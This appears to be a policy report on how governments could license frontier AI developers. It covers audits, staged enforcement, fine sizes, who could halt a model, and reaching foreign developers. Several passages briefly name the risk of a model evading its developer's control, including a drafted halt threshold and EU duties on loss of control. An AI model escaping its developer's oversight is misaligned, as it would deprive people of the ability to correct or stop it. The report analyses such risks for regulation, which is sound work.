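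A provider tests its own service and files the results with the provincial internet regulator, which checks them and passes them to the Cyberspace Administration of China in Beijing. Officials also test the models by asking them questions. The technical standard, which a government committee finished in February 2024, lists 31 risks, including content that undermines the state, discrimination, and violations of privacy. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

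China approved its first services about six months before it finished the standard. Officials began by judging applications case by case, and wrote general requirements after they had seen some.

Waiting times are hard to establish because the regulator publishes the services it has accepted, but not how many providers applied, how many failed or when each one filed. The 16 days for the first group are misleading, since those companies had been talking to officials for months. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company failed its first attempt without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and took months to pass.

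China's tests are also much easier to run than the ones a frontier license would need. An official can read a chatbot's answer and tell whether it breaks the censorship rules, and can repeat the question a thousand times. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes specialists and sometimes laboratory work. The filing requirement covers public services, not training or internal use. The Chinese system is good evidence that a government can process hundreds of AI applications when the standard is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that anyone can quickly judge catastrophic risk.

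### Licensing auditors before requiring audits

Most US proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, would leave much of the checking to independent verification organizations. Private auditors can pay higher salaries than a government office, and several can work at once. The agency would then evaluate a few auditors closely and use their reports to decide on applications.

The government has to publish what an auditor must show before it takes applications and approves some auditors. Those auditors then need time to hire people and arrange access to the models. A law can sensibly require developers to have an audit only after that. If the requirement comes first, developers either have no lawful auditor to hire or can pick anyone they like.

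On September 9, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Nine days later, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved some of the deadlines forward. Illinois will require audits without licensing the auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

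| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 1, 2027 | California publishes its criteria for verification organizations (the statute allowed until January 1, 2028) |
| December 1, 2027 | California's register of auditors is due (the statute allowed until January 1, 2029) |
| 2028 | Illinois's yearly audit duty begins for large frontier developers |
| January 1, 2029 | California bars unregistered auditors from doing audits of compliance with state law |

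The Illinois duty to use auditors therefore begins before California's ban on unregistered auditors. Illinois developers could choose an auditor from California's new list, but nothing seems to require it. The two states would have a better system if they combined California's rules for auditors with Illinois's general duty to use them, since neither state has both.

Under SB 813, an auditor applies by describing its qualifications and the tests it plans to use. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state to consider the auditor's technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest and whether it is free from the developer's control. The state must also write procedures for suspending an auditor, such as after a lapse in cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help develop the standards.

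The law explicitly leaves developers free not to hire one of these organizations. It offers a modest incentive instead, since a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests this could help a company that is sued. An audit could also hurt the company if it found a problem the company didn't fix. California does require independent audits in one narrower area, the safety of children who use companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

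SB 813 also leaves open who decides what is safe enough. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The signed law has no commission, and each auditor proposes its own benchmarks and methods. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that Newsom's advisers have a plan that would move back toward the earlier idea. The state would set mandatory standards, and licensed organizations would turn them into tests and give regulators their full, unredacted findings. The plan needs new legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from December 7.

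The federal discussion draft would do everything in one law. Large developers would have to retain a licensed verification organization within a year of enactment, and again every six months. The one-year deadline looks too tight. Even on its accelerated schedule, California will take nearly eight months just to publish its criteria. A federal agency working at the same speed would have about four months left to receive auditors' applications and approve enough of them.

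### Conflicts of interest and the supply of auditors

The main argument for outside auditors is that developers shouldn't judge themselves. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But an auditor the developer chooses and pays has reasons to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so the work continues.

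California's laws deal with the more obvious conflicts of interest. An organization can accept a market-rate fee from the developer, but the fee can't depend on the result. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) adds that auditors can't negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it or assess their own earlier work. The developer can still hire someone else next year, so auditors still have a subtle incentive to please it.

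Having the government assign auditors would remove the conflict of interest that arises when companies hire their own, and some evidence suggests this works. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. Economists led by Esther Duflo ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so false pollution reports are easier to catch.

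Newsom's advisers suggest that California consider assigning auditors in this way, licensing them, and revoking the licenses of those that lose their independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. Under either plan, an auditor's income would no longer depend directly on being chosen by the developer.

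The shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. In a hypothetical industry where ten developers each needed two audits a year, and each audit took eight people three months, five teams, or 40 people, could do all the work. Even several times that number would be small for an ordinary profession, but these auditors would have to understand frontier models well enough to find what the developer missed, and most people with that skill work for developers. AB 1405 slows recruitment further, since it bars an auditor from assigning someone to a subject they were responsible for at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

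Large accounting firms could help make up the shortage of auditors. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants in good standing from some of its reporting and independence rules because their own board already regulates them. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its written procedures, which is useful for security and incident plans, but they have much less experience testing models for dangerous capabilities. Each auditor's license should therefore specify the kind of evidence the auditor may assess, so that a firm approved to review security controls couldn't also certify that a model can't help make a weapon.

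Even if the government delegates audits, it still needs its own experts to judge their quality and repeat a few of the tests without warning. For the first round of applications, the agency could do the capability tests itself and leave security and incident plans to private auditors, since the methods for auditing those are more mature. It could hand over more of the testing as auditors showed that their results matched its own.

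## Bringing duties and penalties into force in stages

The legislature has to decide what the agency can do about developers who skip the application, lie in it or break their license conditions, and when each power begins. Companies can't know how to avoid fines that start before the standards exist. But if fines start years after the standards exist, a developer that ignores the rules has an advantage over one that pays to follow them.

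### The usual order of enforcement powers

Regulators usually try the mildest power first and move to a stronger one when it fails.

| Power | What it needs before it works | Reason to start it early |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | A duty to answer, and staff to read the replies | Officials need the answers to write standards |
| Corrective order | A standard the company has missed | It fixes honest mistakes without punishing them |
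| Fine | A clear standard and proof of a breach | It makes ignoring an order expensive |
| Suspension | Evidence of danger and a way to appeal | It can prevent harm that money can't repair |
| Criminal penalty | Precise rules and proof of a guilty state of mind | It deters executives personally |

The power to demand information is a good one to bring into force first because it doesn't depend on technical standards. Fines for silence or false answers should take effect on the same day, since companies could otherwise ignore the demands. Corrective orders also suit a new regime because many early breaches will be honest misreadings of the rules. An agency that begins with large fines may spend its first years in court arguing about what the rules meant.

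The power to suspend a model is the main exception to starting with mild penalties. An agency may need it before finishing its ordinary standards, because a fine can't undo the release of a pathogen. At first, the power could cover only emergencies. Criminal penalties for unsafe development should generally wait for precise rules, but penalties for lying don't have to, since knowingly making a materially false statement to a US agency is already a federal crime.

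In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arrange enforcement powers in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and loss of a license at the top. Officials mostly use the powers near the base, and persuasion works because companies know that harsher penalties could follow. On this view, a law could bring every power into force on the same day, and officials could still use the mild ones first.

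### The EU's calendar for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act took a different approach and started its duties for general-purpose models a year before the power to enforce them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The act enters into force |
| July 10, 2025 | The Commission publishes a code of practice, about ten weeks late |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for new models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can investigate, order corrections and impose fines |
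| Late August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office sends its first formal information requests |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for models on the market before August 2, 2025 |

All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold for these heavier duties, or of learning that it will. It may therefore have to notify the Commission before a training run ends, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

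The code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that did not sign have the same legal duties and must prove compliance in some other way. The Commission also said that for the first year it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

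Supervision was also gentle in practice during the first year. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, calls it "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

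The AI Office began by demanding information. Mätzler dates the first demands to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The office asked one group of developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set of demands to more than 30 companies that had not published training data summaries or taken part in informal talks with the office.

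Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". The title probably makes little difference, because the act lets the Commission fine a model provider for failing to answer or for giving a misleading answer. If the replies are inadequate, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

It is hard to tell whether the year without penalties was worthwhile. It gave companies time to prepare, yet more than 30 still lacked a basic public document when it ended. Some may sell only older models, for which the deadline is 2027. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wanted officials to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

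Because older models get extra time, similar models can face very different deadlines. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and has until August 2027 to comply. GPT-5 came out five days after the cutoff and had to comply at once, although the two models score within three points of each other on Epoch AI's index. A developer that just missed the cutoff would have gained two years by launching slightly earlier.

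### Late standards and the 2026 Omnibus

The act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, have been delayed. The main rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. Companies would normally show compliance by following technical standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The Commission had asked for those standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. Many national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

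In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties once the standards and other support were ready, or on a final date at the latest. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, moved the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products to August 2, 2028. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have begun. The delay favored companies that had expected it and waited over those that had already spent money to meet the original date.

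If a duty takes effect only after its standard is published, companies don't have to guess how to comply. But the people who write technical standards often work for the companies that will have to follow them, which gives them a reason to delay. The Commission's original idea of combining this trigger with a final date seems better than using either alone. A US law could require licenses six months after the agency publishes its standards or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, with provisional licenses if the agency still isn't ready.

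The duties for general-purpose models kept their dates, probably because the code of practice took less than ten months to write and didn't have to go through the standards bodies. The Omnibus also added a ban that took effect quickly, on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Officials can recognize that output without waiting for a technical standard.

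### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, a year after its promulgation. The government announced that it would hold off on fines for at least another year, apart from exceptional cases, while companies learned the rules, but their duties apply in the meantime. Most breaches lead first to a corrective order, then to a fine if the company ignores it.

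The grace period saves companies little money, because the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in that amount in about ten seconds. For a firm of that size, the order to correct a problem matters far more than the fine that backs it. The fine might matter more to a small Korean start-up, so the delay probably helps those companies most.

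### New York's unlicensed cannabis shops

New York began licensing cannabis shops before it had an effective way to close unlicensed ones. The state legalized cannabis for adults on March 31, 2021, and created an agency to license sellers. Adults could possess it immediately, but the first licensed recreational shop didn't open until 21 months later, on December 29, 2022.

Unlicensed shops supplied customers in the meantime. By early 2023, city officials estimated that New York City had about 1,500 of them. In May 2023, the state let regulators inspect these shops, seize their stock and fine them up to $20,000 a day. Many stayed open. By early 2024, the state had assessed more than $25 million in fines but collected almost none of it, and closing a shop permanently still usually required going to court. Meanwhile, lawsuits over who could get a license had delayed much of the legal market,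 which had only about 40 shops statewide at the end of 2023.

In April 2024, the legislature changed the law again to let officials padlock many unlicensed shops immediately after an inspection, and to let the city act without waiting for the state. New York City began padlocking shops in May and had closed more than 1,000 by the autumn. That October, a state judge ruled that the city had denied one shop due process, because the sheriff could keep it shut even after a hearing officer recommended reopening it. The city appealed.

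Frontier developers are much easier to find than cannabis shops. Firms that host or modify open-weight models are more like those shops, since there could be thousands of them and each could start with little equipment. If a law requires those firms to have licenses, the agency will need a quick way to stop unlicensed services from the first day, and a hearing officer whose decision binds the agency.

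### How large a fine has to be

The Great American AI Act draft would allow penalties of $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. A Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would set the maximum at $250,000 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day, the larger penalty is about 0.6% of daily revenue and the smaller one about 0.14%. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover would cost the same company $1.95 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

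Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer releases a model 60 days before it gets a license and makes an extra $5 million in profit each day, or $300 million in total. Its expected fine is:

E = p × n × f × d

Here p is the chance that the agency detects and proves the breach, n is the number of violations, f is the daily fine per violation, and d is the number of days. The table uses a daily fine of $1 million.

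| Case | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| One violation, certain detection | $60 million |
| One violation, 50% chance of detection | $30 million |
| Ten violations, 50% chance | $300 million |
| One violation, 50% chance, plus a 30-day suspension of the new model | $105 million |
| One violation, 50% chance, plus a 30-day suspension of all services | About $2.7 billion, mostly lost revenue |

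With a single violation, the developer gains far more than it pays in fines, even if the agency is certain to catch it. With ten violations and a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fines only cancel the gain. How the law defines a violation can therefore matter more than the size of the fine. A fine of $1 million per violation is weak against a large company if releasing an unlicensed model counts as one violation, but it can become a serious penalty if each missing test or each separate product counts.

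A law can also raise the fine for repeat offenders. New York's RAISE Act raises its maximum from $1 million to $3 million after a first violation, which is still small for a frontier developer. If a law instead started at $1 million a day and doubled the fine with each new violation, the ninth would cost $256 million a day, more than the developer's entire revenue.

Better detection raises the expected cost of a violation, as a higher fine does. At a 10% chance of detection, a $3 billion fine would be needed to cancel a $300 million gain, and that is more than the EU's maximum for this company. The AI Office now has an inbox where employees and contractors can report problems anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Detection may get harder, though. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports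 mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

Suspension changes the developer's calculation most if it covers enough of the business. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a fine. He expects corrective orders to outnumber large penalties in the first year of EU enforcement. In the example, however, suspending only the new model for a month still leaves the developer with a profit, while suspending everything would cut off millions of customers over one early release. Congress could create a penalty between these two by letting the agency recover the profits from an unlicensed release and also impose a fine.

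A fine of 3% of turnover would be zero for a start-up with no sales, which is why the EU has the €15 million alternative. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. Neither fine can match the harm from a catastrophe, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage.

### Who could order a model to stop

Proposals in Congress differ on whether officials should need a judge's permission to suspend a model. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

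The government could block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The disaster would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the thresholds mirror those in California's laws. But California uses similar numbers to define the risks that developers must plan for, which is a much lower standard than proving that such a disaster is imminent.

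Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of an assessment. The bill would override some state laws on the same subjects.

Critics focused on the evaluators and the power to halt a model. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that a model would be much harder to block under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act, which provides for emergency orders. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. But Bullock also wrote on X that the proposal was "pretty reasonable" and went further than other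 frontier developers had, though he considered it weaker than FRONTIER.

Anthropic agreed to rewrite the wording on state laws. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Anthropic lost the use of two models to an export order in June. This gives it an obvious interest in a high bar, but also a fair reason to want a judge involved.

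The Senate draft reported in September would apparently give officials more power. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that companies would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

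Early fines would be hard to defend because nobody had settled what "reasonable" meant, and a developer could argue that it had no way of knowing what the law required. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition that included ARI (2026) asked for binding standards set by the government, which would largely solve this problem.

| | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government, with details unsettled |
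| What officials must show | An imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold | That the model is unsafe, with no public test |
| When a court considers it | Before the halt | When the company challenges the decision |
| Status | Private draft, under revision | No published text |

The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). After the election, Cruz said he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

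### Speed and protection from misuse

Officials who must go to a judge first can still act quickly. Under ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the harm is immediate enough. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. If Anthropic's draft left those rules in place, its standard of proof would be a greater obstacle than delay. Officials would have to persuade a judge that an incident was about to cause $1 billion in damage, and Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused that much.

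The case for letting officials act first depends on how much a mistaken halt would cost. Let q be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that would occur while a judge considered the case, and C the cost of a mistaken halt over the same period. Acting first makes sense when:

q × H > (1 − q) × C

Suppose a hearing takes a week and H is $1 billion. If the halt covers one new model that brings in $10 million a day, C is $70 million, and officials should act before the hearing if they think there is more than about a 7% chance that the danger is real. If the halt covers all the services of the company in the earlier example, C is about $1.25 billion, and the chance has to exceed 55%. These sums leave out deaths and customers' losses, so they aren't enough to decide a real case, but they suggest that officials need much stronger evidence to shut down a whole company than to hold back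 one model.

The formula also assumes that officials estimate q honestly. An administration that dislikes a company could exaggerate the danger, and this would be hard to detect if the order were classified or private. After the June export controls, LawAI argued that Congress urgently needed to pass a framework. Anthropic proposes barring every agency but Commerce from acting, which reduces the number of officials who could abuse the power but could leave the government unable to act if the Commerce Department is slow or captured.

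A reasonable compromise is to let the agency stop a single release for a few days without a judge's approval, but require approval beforehand for anything broader. The case for letting the agency act first is strongest when a developer is about to publish model weights, because a week's delay does the developer little harm and a judge who hears the case after publication can no longer prevent copying.

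## Reaching developers in other countries

An order to stop a release works only if somebody within the government's reach has to obey it. A developer whose offices, chips and bank accounts are all in another country can ignore the order. The licensing country can still pressure such a developer, but mostly through the companies the developer does business with, such as app stores and chip suppliers.

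### Four grounds for requiring a license

A country can claim authority over a foreign developer on at least four grounds, and each gives officials a different way to enforce the claim.

| Ground | Whom the law covers | What officials can do if the company has no local assets |
|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Anyone who trains a model in the country | Order the owner of the data center to cut the company off |
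| Nationality | Companies registered in the country, and its citizens anywhere | Punish their own citizens who work for the company |
| Sale to residents | Anyone with customers in the country | Block the website, payments and advertising |
| Chips and cloud services | Anyone who depends on the country's suppliers | Forbid the suppliers to serve the company |

A government can most simply claim jurisdiction over a developer because it trains its models in the country, but this ground is also the easiest to escape, because the developer can rent chips elsewhere. Governments can also restrict what their nationals do abroad, sometimes with surprising effect. In October 2022 the US barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a license, and equipment companies began withdrawing American staff from Chinese plants within days. A similar rule could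 keep Americans from working for an unlicensed foreign AI company, but it wouldn't bind the company's other staff.

Fines have little force against a company whose only presence in a country is its customers, since courts rarely collect another country's penalties. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photos it found online. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU, denied that EU law applied to it, and doesn't appear to have paid.

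The threat of losing customers can work better. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no EU office at the time, but it blocked Italian users and came back about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. In January 2025, however, the Chinese developer DeepSeek told the same regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but Italians could still download its open weights.

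The EU's AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. This gives officials someone to contact, but the provider may not have any money in the EU that they could seize.

### Britain's online gambling law

Britain had a similar problem with online gambling, which companies can also sell from anywhere. An operator previously needed a British license only if at least one piece of its equipment was in Great Britain, according to the Department of Culture, Media and Sport's official notes on the law, *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014*. A company with all its servers in Gibraltar could take bets from British customers without a license from the regulator, the Gambling Commission. It could also advertise to them, as could operators in four places on a government "White List", including the Isle of Man and Antigua and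 Barbuda. By 2014 most of the online market was outside British licensing, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Proportionality challenge to new gambling laws rejected* (2014).

Taylor Wessing's *Gambling* explains that Britain changed its gambling law partly because the government couldn't count on foreign operators to report suspicious betting. The *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014* therefore based the license requirement on where the customer is. An operator now needs a license if people use its service in Great Britain and it "knows or should know" that they do or probably will. A foreign company that doesn't want a license has to keep British customers out. The act also abolished the White List and made it an offense for unlicensed operators to advertise to British customers, wherever their equipment is.

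Parliament took from May 2013 to May 2014 to pass the bill. The sections on advance applications took effect the day it became law, so that operators could apply before they needed a license. The license requirement was due to start on October 1, but a trade association of Gibraltar operators challenged it in the High Court. Osborne Clarke reports that the government postponed the start by a month to give the judge time to decide.

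The judge rejected the challenge on October 10. According to Counsel, he found that the law had legitimate aims and that the operators hadn't shown it would discriminate against them. The operators had suggested "passporting", with Britain relying on approved foreign regulators, but the judge thought this would be neither effective nor achievable. The new rules took effect on November 1. The operators also challenged a separate tax based on the customer's location. In 2017 the EU's top court weakened that case by ruling that EU law treats services sold from Gibraltar to Britain as sales within a single member state (EUbusiness).

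Hundreds of companies now hold British licenses for online gambling, but an unlicensed market remains. The regulator identified 1,000 illegal websites between May 2024 and July 2025 and found no overall increase in their use, according to SBC News (2025). It hasn't put a value on this market, because it publishes only figures it considers reliable.

Other estimates are more alarming. The consultancy H2 Gambling Capital estimates that the licensed share of betting fell from 97% in 2019 to 92% in 2025, while turnover at offshore sites rose from about £5 billion to £16.6 billion (The Straight's *Report says UK illegal gambling market has surged since 2019*). The industry's trade body puts the amount staked on unlicensed sites at about £10 billion a year (PoliticsHome's *The illegal gambling market*, 2026). The industry has a reason to emphasize the problem, since it argues that higher taxes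 drive customers to these sites. Even on H2's figures, licensed companies still take more than nine-tenths of the betting.

Most operators probably applied to keep advertising and taking payments in Britain, and large AI companies would have similar reasons. But unlicensed gambling mainly harms the people who use it, so keeping British customers away from a site protects them. An AI model banned in Britain could still help a criminal abroad attack British computers. Requiring a license to sell in a country gives its government some influence over developers, but it can't protect the public from a developer willing to give up that market.

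### The EU's single license for crypto companies

A developer that sells worldwide might need dozens of licenses if every country followed Britain. The EU avoided this for crypto companies with its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which has applied to exchanges and similar services since December 30, 2024. A company licensed by one member state can serve customers in all 27. A foreign company must set up an office in the EU and have at least one director who lives there. The main exception is for customers who approach the company entirely on their own initiative.

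The rules are the same everywhere, but national regulators weren't equally ready. The Dutch regulator had accepted applications months early and granted its first licenses on December 30. Existing companies could keep operating while they applied, but each country chose for how long, up to July 1, 2026. The Netherlands allowed six months, Germany a year and France the full 18 months. Two similar companies could face deadlines a year apart because they had started in different countries. In December 2025, Poland's president vetoed the law that would have put a regulator in charge, which left Polish companies unable to get a license at home.

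Fast licensing also drew criticism. Malta licensed several large exchanges within weeks of the regime's start. In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, reported that Malta had approved one company before resolving some significant issues. That September the French, Italian and Austrian regulators asked for ESMA to supervise the biggest companies directly, and the French regulator said it might refuse to honor licenses from other states. In December the European Commission proposed moving supervision to ESMA.

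When a license from any one country is valid in all the others, applicants have a reason to choose the quickest or least demanding regulator, and that regulator's mistakes affect every country. Frontier AI has so few developers that a single body could review them all. The EU has done something similar by having its AI Office, rather than 27 national authorities, supervise general-purpose models.

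### Export licenses for chips

The US can put pressure on foreign developers, even those with no American customers, through the chips they need. It already required licenses to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese developer could rent the same chips from a data center in a third country.

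BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, restricted remote access to GPUs with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS counts the computing across linked sites, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between buildings.

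The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the chip speed assumed earlier, 750 chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second, so they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. But they could match the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5, the strong Chinese open-weight model, in about seven and a half months. The rule would therefore slow the largest training runs far more than the smaller ones that already produce good models.

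Suppliers have to do much of the checking. They are expected to keep records of how the data center screens its customers, and if the data center won't share that information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The rule can also apply to chips already in place if the data center later starts serving a restricted customer (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Data centers that were already serving one have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS can stop further shipments to a data center in Malaysia, for example, even though it may not be able to fine the data center.

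Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, unless they are going to a company headquartered in the US. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A later administration that wanted to restore the category would have to write a new rule.

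These licenses depend mainly on who will use the chips and where, not on whether the resulting model is safe. The US might refuse a license to a careful Chinese developer but not require one for a reckless developer in an allied country. To turn export control into AI licensing, the US would have to make chip supplies depend on the developer's safety record as well.

Enforcement has also been poor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on December 3 that he believed computers with the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The government has let many more chips through legally. In November a House committee disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved sales involving more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'*.

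### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress is close to taking some of these decisions away from the Commerce Department. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, data center chips with a processing performance of at least 4,800 would need a license for each sale to China and other countries of concern, and Congress would get 30 days' notice before any approval. Commerce would have to refuse every application for chips above 21,000. It could still license Nvidia's H200, at nearly 16,000, but would generally have to refuse applications for Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips.

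The bill would also cancel all existing licenses for these sales on the day it became law. Commerce would then have to reject every new application, within one business day, until two weeks after it sent Congress a national AI strategy. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so delays at Commerce could extend the ban. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the same weakness.

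The House version passed the Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 2 in January. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the bill would let Congress block a license by joint resolution. This power is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution.

By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported chips, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this greatly improves their chances, though Congress still has to pass the bill. The act would now block sales of Blackwell-level chips for at least 18 months.

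Huang's main argument against such limits is that they give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its products. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest case against the restrictions. It also matters for licensing, because the US can no longer use chip supplies to influence Chinese developers if they can eventually buy everything they need at home.

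### International options

A group of countries could cooperate in several ways, from accepting each other's licenses to stopping development together.

| Option | Who proposes it | What must exist at home first |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Gibraltar's operators wanted it for gambling, and the EU uses it for crypto | Licensing in each country, with similar standards |
| Certified jurisdictions | Robert Trager and colleagues | National rules that an outside body can audit |
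| Inspection agency | Haydn Belfield | A register, safety standards and a legal right of entry |
| Treaty halt | Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Records of large chip clusters and the power to shut them down |

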